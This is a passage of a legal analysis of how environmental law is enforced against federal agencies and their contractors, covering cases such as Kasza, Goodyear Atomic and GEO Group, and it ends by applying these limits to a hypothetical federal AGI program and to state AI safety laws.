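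These exemptions are separate from the ones President Trump gave to coal plants and other industrial sites in 2025. He granted those under the Clean Air Act's section on hazardous air pollutants, which also covers private companies. To use that section, the President must find that the technology to meet a standard is not available and that an exemption serves national security. In *A Free Pass to Polluters*, the environmental group NRDC, which opposes those exemptions, counts seven uses of the section in 2025.

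### Jet training over the Owyhee desert

Air Force pilots train over a remote desert where Idaho, Oregon and Nevada meet. To practice evading missiles, they release flares and chaff, which consists of aluminum-coated fibers that confuse radar. In 2023 the Oregon Natural Desert Association sued the Air Force, arguing that it needed a Clean Water Act permit because some of this material fell into waterways. According to KLCC, the group feared that aluminum and copper would poison native trout, while federal environmental reviews had found that the amount of metal would be minuscule.

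On April 20, 2026, *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force's Jet Fighter Training Operations* (Trump, 2026) exempted the training from nearly all federal, state and local water pollution requirements for one year. The determination names the Oregon lawsuit and states that the exemption does not imply that the Air Force would otherwise have needed a permit.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argued that "excessive regulation threatens operational effectiveness" but did not identify any exercise that the Clean Water Act had disrupted. It also said the training would still meet "the toughest Federal standards". The only standards under the Act that the determination leaves in force are those for new sources, toxic pollutants and waste sent to sewage plants, which the Act does not let the President waive.

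The association dropped its suit in early May. Mealey's *Exemption Memorandum Generates Dismissal Of Oregon Air Force Base CWA Suit* (2026) reports that the dismissal was without prejudice, so the group can sue again. In the Justice Department's *Challenge Dropped to Air Force's Fighter Jet Training Operations in Eastern Oregon* (2026), a senior official welcomed the result and said Congress had given the President this authority for certain military operations.

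One memorandum could end the case partly because a citizen cannot win punitive fines from a federal agency under the Clean Water Act. The group's main remedy was therefore an injunction against future discharges, and discharges during the exemption do not violate the requirements that the President has waived. In a RCRA case, a claim for fines over earlier violations might survive.

The group could have challenged the exemption itself. The Act lets the President exempt an "effluent source", and flights across three states may not qualify, especially since the same clause provides a separate procedure for exempting types of aircraft. But Craig Johnston, a law professor at Lewis & Clark College, told KLCC that the exemption made the suit "almost impossible to win", because the Supreme Court had signaled to lower courts that it would take national security claims very seriously.

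### What the Area 51 workers won

The Air Force has a secret base near Groom Lake, Nevada, commonly known as Area 51. Former workers and their families alleged that the government had burned hazardous waste there in open trenches in the late 1970s and early 1980s. They blamed the smoke for breathing problems, cancers and skin rashes, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. In 1994 they brought two citizen suits under RCRA, one against EPA and one against the Air Force. The Ninth Circuit decided the appeals in both suits in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998).

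Stella Kasza and several anonymous workers sued EPA, alleging that it had neglected its duties under RCRA. The law required EPA to inspect the base every year and the Air Force to inventory its hazardous waste sites, and it made the inspection reports and the inventory public. After the plaintiffs sued, EPA inspected the base between December 1994 and March 1995. The Air Force submitted an inventory, and the two agencies signed an agreement on future compliance.

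The courts then dismissed the inspection and inventory claims as moot. But the trial judge, Philip Pro, found that the lawsuit had caused EPA to act, which entitled the plaintiffs to legal costs. He awarded fees for 586 of the 1,215 hours they claimed, and the Ninth Circuit told him to explain the reduction.

The plaintiffs also briefly won on disclosure. Pro held that RCRA had no exception for classified information, so EPA had to publish the inspection and inventory reports unless the President exempted the base. He gave the government time to obtain an exemption. On September 29, 1995, President Clinton exempted the base from any waste rule that would require disclosure of classified information to unauthorized people. The rest of the waste law continued to apply there (Federal Register, 1995).

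Kasza objected that this was a "rolling exemption", because any document that an official later classified would become exempt without a new decision by the President. The Ninth Circuit replied that a President who can exempt a base from every requirement can also exempt it from a single requirement. This is a good defense of a narrow exemption, but it does not fully answer Kasza's complaint that officials other than the President would decide what the exemption covered.

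Clinton renewed the exemption in 1996 and 1997, and Bush issued another in 2003, according to the Federal Register. If the exemption has since lapsed, EPA would probably have to rely on an argument it made in *Kasza*, that the criminal law against revealing classified information overrides RCRA's disclosure rules. The Ninth Circuit did not rule on that argument because Clinton's exemption already protected the reports.

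### How secrecy ended the case against the Air Force

Helen Frost, a worker's widow, and several anonymous workers sued over the waste itself. They asked the court for a declaration that the Air Force had broken the law, an injunction against burning and transporting waste, and fines. Clinton's exemption did not block these claims, because the Air Force still had to follow RCRA's rules on storing and disposing of waste. The obstacle was the state secrets privilege, a rule made by judges that lets the government withhold military secrets from a lawsuit.

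The Supreme Court set out the procedure for claiming the state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The head of the department responsible for the information must personally consider it and make a formal claim. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret. If so, the privilege is absolute, however badly the plaintiff needs the evidence.

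A case can sometimes continue without the secret evidence, but the judge can dismiss it if the plaintiff cannot prove a violation without that evidence, if secrecy deprives the defendant of a valid defense, or if the very subject of the case is secret.

Sheila Widnall, the Secretary of the Air Force, claimed the privilege for ten categories of information, including "security sensitive environmental data". She explained that foreign intelligence services analyze air, water and soil to learn what a base is doing. The presence or absence of a chemical can reveal or rule out a capability, and a list of a base's waste reveals much of what it uses. She also relied on the "mosaic theory", which holds that harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined.

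Her explanation is a serious argument for secrecy about waste from current projects. It is less obviously convincing for trenches that had burned more than ten years earlier, but outsiders cannot judge because her full reasons were in a classified declaration. The Ninth Circuit's judges read the declaration in private and accepted her claim of secrecy. As a result, Frost could not use any evidence that hazardous waste had ever been at the base, which all eleven of her legal claims required her to prove. The court also held that the subject of the case was itself a state secret and upheld the judgment for the Air Force.

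The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. No court ever decided whether the Air Force had burned waste illegally. The Justice Department's environmental crimes lawyers had investigated but closed their file before the Ninth Circuit ruled. A single team of Justice Department lawyers had defended both the Air Force and EPA while EPA was inspecting the Air Force, and the Ninth Circuit refused to disqualify them.

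Judge A. Wallace Tashima agreed with the result but not with the majority's view that the privilege and RCRA's exemption clause could both apply to the same records. He wrote that both exist "to keep state secrets secret", and that Congress had made the President responsible for doing so under RCRA. An exemption expires after a year, when the President must report it to Congress. Under the majority's ruling, a department head can withhold the same information indefinitely without the President's approval.

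The majority answered that the privilege is still useful when a site has no exemption, because a trial based mostly on public records might require one item that would be dangerous to disclose. That is possible, but Tashima's reading fits the design of RCRA better, since an agency with a real secret could ask the President for an exemption. That reading would not have saved Frost's suit, because Clinton's exemption covered the classified environmental data that the Air Force was withholding.

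### The Navy's bunkers in Hawaii

The Supreme Court had already considered a case in which secrecy made a duty under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) impossible to enforce. NEPA requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects in advance and, if those effects could be significant, to write a detailed environmental impact statement, but it does not limit pollution.

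In the 1970s the Navy built 48 earth-covered bunkers at West Loch, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, that could hold nuclear weapons. Navy rules forbade it to confirm or deny that any were there. The Navy concluded in a short environmental assessment that the bunkers would have no significant effect, so it did not prepare a full environmental impact statement. In March 1978 local opponents sued, arguing that the assessment had ignored the risk of a nuclear accident close to three air facilities.

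As a compromise, the Ninth Circuit ordered the Navy to publish a "hypothetical" statement describing the effects of storing nuclear weapons at West Loch without admitting that it would store any. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981). Justice William Rehnquist wrote that NEPA does not mention hypothetical statements and leaves public disclosure to the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts classified material.

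Rehnquist added that the Navy would need a statement only if it proposed to store nuclear weapons at West Loch, not merely because the bunkers could hold them. Whether the Navy had made such a proposal was secret. The Navy still had to consider the environment in its decision and might have to write a statement for internal use. But Rehnquist wrote in the opinion, reprinted by FindLaw, that whether the Navy had complied was "beyond judicial scrutiny".

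Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Brennan, thought the majority had understated the military's duty under NEPA. He pointed out that the law has no exception for classified projects, and argued that the military should publish any parts of a statement it can safely separate from the secret ones. Publishing those parts would inform the public in some cases, but it would not have helped the opponents in Hawaii, because even the existence of a statement could be secret.

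A later court applied the ruling to another Navy site that might have held nuclear weapons. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Laine v. Weinberger*, the court also refused to require a public statement about conventional weapons there, because that information was classified too.

### The case for and against these powers

Exemption clauses address a legitimate concern about applying ordinary law to the military. In *Hancock v. Train*, the Supreme Court feared that a state could close a federal installation by refusing it a permit. Because the President can grant exemptions in emergencies, Congress can impose strict duties at other times, and the President must take responsibility for suspending them. An exemption can also leave most of a law in force, as Clinton's order for Groom Lake did.

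The Defense Department, which trains at hundreds of installations, told Congress that applying for separate, temporary exemptions under these clauses was too burdensome for exercises that recur every year. Beginning in fiscal 2003, it asked for broader exemptions from six environmental laws. Congress granted versions of the exemptions concerning migratory birds, marine mammals and endangered species, but not those concerning air pollution, waste and Superfund.

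In 2008, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that environmental rules had caused some military training to be canceled, delayed or changed. Readiness data did not show that this had made the military less prepared overall, and GAO's *Military Training* concluded that the Department of Defense had not made a sound case for additional exemptions. However, regulators had not identified any environmental harm from the bird and endangered species exemptions that Congress had already granted.

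Opponents of presidential exemptions can object that the test is vague and that courts have no clear role. The majority in *Kasza* suggested that a citizen might be able to challenge the President's finding of "paramount interest", but Tashima doubted that judges would ever overrule one. The Oregon case strengthens this criticism because Trump exempted the Air Force during a lawsuit without publicly explaining why the training could not continue under a permit.

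The stronger objection is to the state secrets privilege, because it does not expire and can stop a court from finding out whether an agency broke the law. Secrecy can still allow some enforcement. Widnall said that Nevada officials with security clearances had been able to enter the Groom Lake base since 1990 to monitor and enforce environmental law. But the public cannot see their inventory records or EPA's inspection report, so the workers could not check whether either regulator was doing its job.

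## Enforcement against the contractors who run government sites

Companies and universities run many federal sites under contract, so the contractor is a possible defendant as well as the agency. EPA calls these sites "government-owned/contractor-operated", and they include most Energy Department laboratories. The Department spends about 90 percent of its budget through contracts and financial assistance, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit of the Department of Energy's Management of Contractor Fines, Penalties* (2016). Most of that money goes to contractors that manage sites or clean them up.

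A contractor that runs a government site does not have the government's sovereign immunity, so regulators can use remedies against the contractor that they cannot use against the agency. But the contractor shares some of the site's protection from state law, and its contract may let it bill the agency for a fine.

### Naming the contractor as the operator

Many environmental duties fall on a site's operator as well as its owner. RCRA's permit rules define the operator as the person responsible for a site's overall operation, and a contractor that manages hazardous waste will usually qualify. A 1994 EPA policy lets regional offices act against the agency, the contractor or both, and directs them to treat the contractor like any other private violator. EPA can order the contractor to correct the problem, fine it, or ask the Justice Department to sue it. The Justice Department's objection to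 lawsuits between agencies does not apply to suits against contractors, as F. Henry Habicht told Congress in 1987.

Enforcement against contractors matters most where EPA has little power over the agency itself. EPA generally cannot fine an Army base for polluting a river, but it can seek a fine from a contractor running the plant that discharged the pollution. It can also issue a Superfund cleanup order to a contractor without the Attorney General's agreement.

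Under EPA's policy, staff should consider how much control the contractor has over the activity, how much the contractor is to blame, and whether long negotiations with the agency have delayed compliance. EPA had already used two of these reasons in the 1980s. At the Lone Star Army Ammunition Plant, it proposed to fine the contractor because the company managed the hazardous waste and could correct the violations. At the Ravenna Army Ammunition Plant, it proposed to fine the contractor after lengthy correspondence with the government had failed.

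The Lone Star case is the better model because a fine is most useful against someone who can fix the problem. At Ravenna, EPA seems to have been pressuring the Army through its contractor, at a time when EPA had few ways to pressure the Army directly.

States also name contractors in enforcement orders. On February 11, 2026, New Mexico took three enforcement actions over Los Alamos National Laboratory, with fines of nearly $16 million, according to Nuclear News' *New Mexico holds DOE's feet to fire in removal of LANL waste* (2026). The state accused the Energy Department of failing to prioritize the cleanup of old waste. Its hazardous waste orders also name Triad, which runs the laboratory, and N3B, the cleanup contractor. A separate order over groundwater names the Department and N3B. They contested it together in the Department of Energy's *Request for Hearing and Answer to Compliance Order*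 (2026).

Naming a company could help the state most in the groundwater order, because federal agencies are still immune from punitive fines for water pollution. The joint answer also suggests a limit to this tactic, since a contractor that shares a defense with its main customer is unlikely to tell the regulator that the customer caused the violation.

### State law at a federally owned site

Intergovernmental immunity can block a state from fining a contractor, because it protects the federal work done at a site even when a company does that work. It does not block fines by EPA. The Supreme Court explained this protection of federal work in Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller (1988), a workers' compensation case.

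Goodyear Atomic ran a government-owned plant near Piketon, Ohio, that made nuclear fuel for the Navy. In 1980 a mechanic there, Esto Miller, fell from a scaffold after his glove apparently caught on a protruding bolt. He received about $9,000 in workers' compensation and asked for more, citing a state safety rule that forbade projecting parts on scaffolds. Ohio's constitution adds 15 to 50 percent to an award when a violation of such a rule causes the injury, and the state recovers the money by raising the employer's premiums. Goodyear argued that Ohio was in effect regulating safety at a federal plant.

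In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote for the Supreme Court that a state may not directly regulate a federally owned site performing a federal function, even if a contractor runs it, unless Congress clearly authorizes the regulation. He noted that a contractor had also run the Paducah plant in *Hancock v. Train*. But the Court ruled for Miller because a 1936 statute let states apply their workers' compensation laws to federal property just as they did elsewhere, and several states had extra awards like Ohio's when Congress passed it. Marshall therefore did not have to decide whether the award amounted to direct regulation.

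Under the ruling, a state's power to regulate a plant depends on who owns it. State law applies to a company-owned plant unless Congress has displaced it, but direct state regulation of a government-owned plant is invalid unless Congress has allowed it.

A state that wants to fine a contractor at a federal site therefore needs Congress's permission, which is usually in the statute's federal-facilities section. Permission is easy to show for hazardous waste, because the 1992 Act explicitly covers punitive fines, but harder for water pollution. The Clean Water Act clearly lets states apply their permits and limits to federal sites, but a contractor could cite *Goodyear* to argue that Congress never clearly let states impose punitive fines there. The state could answer that the Fernald decision protected the Treasury, not private companies. The state's answer seems stronger, but neither decision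 settles the point.

Intergovernmental immunity also bars states from discriminating against federal contractors. In 2018 Washington State made it easier for contract workers at Hanford to get workers' compensation by presuming that the cleanup work had caused certain illnesses. The presumption lasted for the worker's life, and only clear and convincing evidence could overcome it. The law did not cover state employees at Hanford or employees of private companies without federal contracts. The federal government paid the contract workers' claims.

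In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down Washington's law. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that a state may raise the federal government's costs through a neutral law but may not single out the government or its contractors. The Court held that the compensation statute under which Goodyear had lost did not authorize Washington's law, because the statute could reasonably be read as only letting states extend their general laws to federal sites. Breyer also worried that a state could give its residents generous benefits if the federal government, rather than the state's own voters, had to pay for them.

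That is a sound reason for the rule, although Hanford's workers do face unusual hazards. While the case was pending, Washington rewrote the law to cover anyone working at a "radiological hazardous waste facility". The Court still decided the case because $17 million to $37 million in earlier claims could depend on it. It did not rule on the new law, so it left open how far a state can go by using neutral terms to describe a group made up mostly of federal contractors.

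A state is safest fining contractors for pollution under its general law. If any operator in the state can be fined up to $10,000 a day for storing hazardous waste illegally, so can a contractor at a federal laboratory. A $20,000 maximum that applied only to Energy Department contractors would be unconstitutional unless Congress had clearly allowed it.

### Acting on the government's instructions

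A contractor may also argue that it only did what the agency told it to do. This defense comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). The government had hired a company to build dikes in the Missouri River and, as expected, the work washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable because the government had validly authorized the work and the company had followed its instructions.

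Some contractors, including GEO Group, have called this protection "derivative sovereign immunity". GEO runs an immigration detention center in Aurora, Colorado. Former detainees sued over a policy that made them clean common areas without pay, under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and over a policy of paying them $1 a day for other work. GEO said the government had authorized both policies. The trial judge found nothing in the contract that required them, and GEO tried to appeal before the trial.

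In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided on February 25, 2026, all nine Supreme Court Justices agreed that GEO had to wait for a final judgment before appealing the denial of *Yearsley* protection. Justice Elena Kagan explained in her opinion, reprinted by FindLaw, that an immunity protects a defendant from trial whether or not it broke the law. *Yearsley* protects a contractor only if it acted lawfully, so it is a defense to liability, not an immunity. Kagan added that the government's immunity does not extend to those who act on its behalf. The Justice Department had supported the detainees suing GEO on this question.

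In *Court rejects ICE contractor's right to immediate appeal*, Mann doubts that the ruling will change much about what contractors can appeal before trial. The ruling still matters to a contractor accused of pollution, because the contractor may have to hand over documents and go through a trial before an appeals court considers its defense.

The *Yearsley* defense should rarely excuse a contractor's breach of environmental law. If an Energy Department official tells a contractor to burn hazardous waste without the permit that RCRA requires, the defense fails because the Department must also obey RCRA, so the official cannot validly authorize the burning. A presidential exemption would probably change that result. If the official approves burning within the limits of a permit and the contractor exceeds them, the defense fails because the contractor went beyond its instructions.

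Whether *Yearsley* applies to a regulator's fine is also uncertain. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result in *GEO Group*, described *Yearsley* as protecting contractors from claims for damages.

### Who pays the fine

The agency's instructions matter more when the contractor seeks reimbursement for a fine. Under the general federal contracting rule, *31.205-15 Fines, penalties, and mischarging costs*, the government does not reimburse fines for a contractor's violations. The exception is a fine incurred by following specific contract terms or written instructions from the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract. The company that burned waste on the Department's orders would therefore still owe the state a fine, but it could charge the fine to the Department if the contracting officer gave the order in writing.

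The Energy Department also has a standard clause, *970.5231-4 Preexisting conditions* (2000), that requires it to reimburse a new contractor for civil liabilities, including fines, that arise from anything that happened before the contractor took over, such as old contamination. The regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *970.3170 Contract clause* (2000) requires a version of this clause in every contract to manage and operate a Department site.

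Suppose a company takes over a laboratory on October 1, 2024. In 2026 the state fines the company $200,000, as the site's operator, because drums that an earlier contractor buried in 2015 have leaked. If Congress has appropriated the money, the Department reimburses the company in full and so ends up paying the fine itself.

Suppose the state also fines the company $200,000 because the company's staff left new drums of solvent in a shed for longer than the law allows. Nobody at the Department told them to do this, so the general rule applies and the company pays the fine itself. It could charge the fine to the Department only if the contract or a written instruction had required it to leave the drums there.

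Some violations have more than one cause. If the company finds the old drums and lets the leak get worse, it is responsible for the worsening. The clause also requires a contractor new to a site to inspect it and promptly report likely problems.

Under the *FFDG Prime Contract* for Fermilab, a physics laboratory in Illinois, whoever caused a violation bears the fine, regardless of whom the regulator names. The contractor must accept violation notices in its own name. If the regulator names only the contractor, the contractor leads the negotiations, but the Department of Energy can reject any settlement that would be charged to the contract. The regulator may therefore still need the Department's approval to settle.

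The Department enforces the rule against reimbursing fines. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Management of Contractor Fines, Penalties and Legal Costs* (2009) found that contractors had incurred almost $12 million in fines over five years and that the Department had not reimbursed them for these fines. The total includes fines for violations of non-environmental laws. The fines averaged about $2.4 million a year, which is not much across all of the Department's contractors. In 2023 the Department committed more than $36 billion to contracts for its sites, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Inspector General's Budget Estimates for Audits of Certain Contractors' Costs Need Improvement* (2025).

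The system is weaker at controlling legal costs. The DOE Office of Inspector General recalled in 2016 that the 2009 audit had also found that the Department reimbursed questionable legal costs connected to fines. From fiscal 2009 to 2013, the Department reimbursed more than $84 million in contractors' legal costs of all kinds. A company that can pass on its lawyers' fees but not the fine has a reason to keep contesting the fine. The Government Accountability Office also warned that these contractors can withdraw federal money without first submitting an invoice for review, so an improper charge may be discovered only in a later audit.

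A fine also cannot make a contractor do work that the Department will not fund. If a laboratory needs a new treatment plant, the contractor can ask for one, but the Department and Congress control the budget. Fining the contractor may punish the party with less power over the violation, so states have good reason to name the agency as well, as New Mexico did.

Indemnity, the government's promise to cover a contractor's losses, mainly concerns claims by other people. If a neighbor sues over a contaminated well, the Department's clause *970.5228-1 Insurance—litigation and claims* (2013) generally reimburses the judgment or settlement and the legal costs that insurance does not cover. It excludes losses that the contractor's managers caused through willful misconduct, bad faith or a failure to use prudent business judgment. For a nonprofit contractor, such as a university, the exclusion for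 poor judgment applies only if the contract says so. The clause also excludes costs that other rules disallow, so a contractor cannot use it to recover the fine for the drums in the shed.

For nuclear accidents, the Price-Anderson Act provides a separate and much larger indemnity against claims by the public. The Department can still fine most of the contractors it has indemnified, and their suppliers, for breaking its nuclear safety rules, under a regulation reproduced by FindLaw.

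## How these barriers would apply to a federal AGI program

### What is operating and what is planned

No federal agency has publicly announced a program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) itself. The best-known proposal for one is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of the commission's ten key recommendations to Congress is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, which it defines as AI that at least matches people in every kind of thinking. Under the plan, which remains a recommendation, the executive branch would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Secretary of Defense would give the project top priority for supplies. Companies would therefore do much of the work.

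The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is already operating. Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* notes that the order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Its aim is narrower than AGI. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) says the mission is meant to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. In its first year the mission started 297 research projects at 369 institutions and brought a supercomputer called Lux online at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. One project uses AI to design and license nuclear plants, and another simulates the electric grid. The Department now calls the technology "Super Intelligence", while the White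 House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) called it AI, but the new name is not evidence that anyone at the laboratories is building AGI.

In October 2026 Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

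The large AI data centers planned for federal land have not been built. The most advanced plan is for the uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky, for which the Atomic Energy Commission declined to seek a state air permit in the 1970s. The investment firm Brookfield would develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt data center there, and NextEra Energy would build and own 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation at or near the site. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the private investment is more than $100 billion and construction is expected to finish in 2031. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) reports a similar project at the Portsmouth uranium plant in Ohio. At Savannah River in South Carolina, the government has chosen the engineering company Amentum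 to negotiate a lease for a data center with 2 gigawatts of its own power, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

### Gas turbines without a permit

No court has ruled on a government AGI program, so we have to infer how environmental law would apply to one from cases about uranium plants and military bases. The most likely dispute is over electricity. Suppose a program site in Kentucky needs more power than the grid can supply, and its operator runs gas turbines for 300 days without the required state air permit. If Kentucky law allows a fine of $10,000 a day, the total could reach $3 million. Under the Clean Air Act, a federal court could fine a company up to $124,426 a day (the figure in the NAACP's suit against xAI), or about $37.3 million for the same 300 days.

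If the Energy Department's own staff run the turbines, Kentucky can order the Department to get a permit and can ask a court for an injunction. It can also collect the $3 million, because the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, lets states fine federal agencies for air pollution. Georgia, which is in the Eleventh Circuit, could get an injunction but no fine. EPA can order the Department to comply and impose an administrative penalty, but it cannot sue, and the Department can ask the President to cancel the penalty. People living nearby can seek an injunction but probably not fines.

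The President could also exempt the turbines from the state permit requirement for a year at a time. But the exemption clause does not let the President waive the national standards for new sources of pollution, which would generally apply to newly built turbines.

A contractor that runs the turbines on government property has less protection than the agency. EPA can fine the company and ask the Justice Department to sue it, and the objection to lawsuits between agencies does not apply. The Justice Department might still refuse for policy reasons. Neighbors can seek fines as well as an injunction, since the company is a "person" without sovereign immunity. Kentucky can probably fine it too. Intergovernmental immunity protects a federally owned site even when a company runs it, but in Kentucky the agency itself would have to pay such a fine, so the contractor could hardly claim more protection.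 In Georgia the contractor would have a better argument, though no court seems to have ruled on it.

The contractor might not bear the cost of a fine. In a race to build AGI, the contracting officer may well tell the contractor in writing to start the turbines before the permit arrives. Under the general contracting rule, the contractor could then charge the fine to the Department. The President's exemption would probably cover these turbines too, because they belong to the agency.

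If a private company owns the turbines and only sells computing to the program, it is in nearly the same legal position as any other company, so Kentucky, EPA and the neighbors can use their ordinary powers against it. The exemption for federal sites should not apply, because the turbines are not an agency's source of pollution. However, a separate exemption for hazardous air pollutants can cover private plants. The Paducah project would have roughly this arrangement. Kentucky's utility regulator must approve its power agreement, which shows that the project's planners expect at least some state law to apply.

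The main federal barrier to enforcing environmental law against the private company is the Justice Department's control over lawsuits. It can decline to file EPA's case, and it claims the power to dismiss the neighbors' case. A trial judge rejected that claim in October 2026, but the question is likely to reach an appeals court.

| Who runs the turbines | EPA | Kentucky | Neighbors | Main barriers |
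|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency staff | Order and administrative penalty, but no lawsuit | Order, injunction and fine | Injunction; fines doubtful | The President can cancel EPA's penalty or exempt the turbines |
| Contractor on government property | Order, penalty, and a lawsuit if the Justice Department agrees | Order, injunction and probably a fine | Injunction and fines | The same exemption; the agency may reimburse the fine |
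| Private company under contract | Order, penalty, and a lawsuit if the Justice Department agrees | Order, injunction and fine | Injunction and fines | The Justice Department may refuse to sue and claims it can dismiss the neighbors' suit |

Military secrecy could affect any of these cases, but it is a weak defense in a case about turbines, because the government would find it hard to argue that a large power plant beside a public road is a secret. It might still withhold figures on the computers' electricity use.

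Oak Ridge, Paducah, Portsmouth and Savannah River are all in the Fourth or Sixth Circuit, where states can collect such fines from agencies. The states that host these sites are therefore in a better position than most. They would lose this advantage for turbines run by agency staff if the Supreme Court resolved the appeals courts' split in the government's favor.

A fine of $37.3 million is less than 0.04 percent of the planned investment at Paducah. An injunction that stopped the turbines for six months could do far more harm to a program trying to finish before China. The government would therefore fight hardest against an injunction, and a judge might be reluctant to grant one. In the Vieques case, the Supreme Court let the Navy keep bombing without a permit, partly out of concern for national defense.

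How the government organized the program would therefore affect who could enforce the law against it. The commission's plan relies on contracts, so it would leave most enforcement powers intact if the companies kept their own buildings and power plants. A government takeover would weaken those powers. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) calls for the government to seize the AI companies because he considers them deeply dangerous. Outsiders can enforce environmental law most easily when private companies own and run the data centers, and they would find it hardest if agency staff ran them after a seizure. Congress could avoid some of this loss by keeping the companies as separate corporations, because a government-owned corporation does not always share the government's immunity.

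### A licensing law that never mentions the government

Environmental law regulates the turbines but not the AI, so suppose Congress passes a safety statute that bars any person from training an advanced AI system without a license from a new federal regulator. Any person who trains one without a license owes up to $1 million a day. The regulator can impose the fine itself or go to court, and states and citizens can sue "any person" who violates the law. Congress does not define "person" or mention federal agencies.

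A company that trained a model for 200 days without a license would owe up to $200 million. If Energy Department staff did the same, the Department would almost certainly owe nothing, and it might not have broken the law.

Environmental statutes have federal-facilities sections that expressly bind federal agencies. The AI law has no such section, and courts ordinarily presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government. A judge could decide that the context overcomes this presumption, since a law about the most dangerous AI makes little sense if it exempts what could be the largest developer. But if the presumption holds, the program would not need a license. Enforcers would then be worse off than Ohio was in the Fernald case, because there would be no licensing duty for a court to enforce.

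Even if a judge found that the program needed a license, the reasoning of *Department of Energy v. Ohio* would block the $200 million fine. A state that sued would have to show that Congress had clearly accepted such fines in a statute. It would have less statutory text to rely on than Ohio did, and Ohio lost even though the citizen-suit sections named the United States as a possible defendant. The 2024 *Kirtz* decision would not help the state either, because the plaintiff there won under a statute that defined "person" to include government agencies.

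The regulator would also face the clear-statement rule of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which kept the housing department from bringing charges against another agency in 1994. OLC repeated the rule in 1997, quoting the Supreme Court's reluctance to assume that Congress meant to enter "dangerous constitutional thickets". It is safe to infer that OLC would also refuse to help an AI regulator, because the hypothetical AI law, like the housing law, does not clearly authorize enforcement against other federal agencies.

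The AI regulator therefore could not fine the program through its own procedure, whereas EPA can fine federal agencies that way under the air, waste and drinking water laws. It could not sue the program either, for the same reason that EPA cannot sue the Army. Before 2026, Congress might have tried to make the regulator independent of the President so that its dispute with the program would look more real to a court, but *Trump v. Slaughter* makes that much harder.

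Contractors might gain protection too. A company that trained the model for the government would still be a "person", so it would appear to need a license. But it could raise the *Yearsley* defense, arguing that the government had validly authorized the training. That defense usually fails in pollution cases because the same law binds the agency. If the AI law did not bind the agency, the company would have a better argument that the agency could lawfully authorize unlicensed training. The regulator could answer that the company needed a license even if the agency did not, and that *Yearsley* concerned compensation, not fines. The regulator's answer seems stronger, but a badly drafted statute would leave the question unsettled.

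### California's and New York's laws

Congress has not passed a licensing law like the one above, but states have passed AI safety laws. California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), it requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general enforces its civil penalty. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes a "frontier developer" under that law as a person who has trained a sufficiently large model.

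Neither law would likely bind a program run by federal staff, even if the law's definitions covered it. Intergovernmental immunity would prevent the state from enforcing its law against the program unless Congress clearly waived that immunity. Kentucky can require an air permit at Paducah only because Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, and Congress has passed nothing similar for AI safety. California therefore could not order federal staff to publish their safety plans.

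The wording of the state laws creates further gaps. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. Goodwin (2025) notes that this definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. That exclusion matters most for private contractors. A California company that built models for both the public and the program would still be a developer under the Act, but it could argue that its safety plans did not have to address risks from the government's lawful use of its models.

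New York's law applies to developers who make their models available in the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A federal program that kept its model for the government's own use might never do that. The law's heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state now identifies these by revenue instead of computing power. An agency gets its money from Congress and may have no revenue in the relevant sense.

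A contractor-run laboratory would be a closer case. Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island leads the Genesis Mission's project on the electric grid. If the laboratory trained a model above New York's threshold, the company that runs it might count as a developer. But the federal government owns the site, so New York would need clear permission from Congress to regulate the work there, under *Goodyear*. New York would have a much stronger claim against a company that trained the model in its own building, even under a federal contract, if the law treated federal contractors like everyone else.

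### The words that would change each result

Congress could solve most of these problems when it drafted the AI statute. Pollution law offers tested wording for almost all of them.

| Question | If the statute is silent | What Congress would have to write |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program need a license? | Probably not | Every department, agency and instrumentality of the United States must comply, including with licensing rules, in the same manner as a private developer |
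| Can a state or citizen win fines for past violations? | No | "Person" includes federal agencies throughout the Act, and the United States waives immunity from civil penalties, whether punitive or coercive |
| Can the regulator fine the program itself? | No | The regulator may impose administrative penalties on federal agencies |
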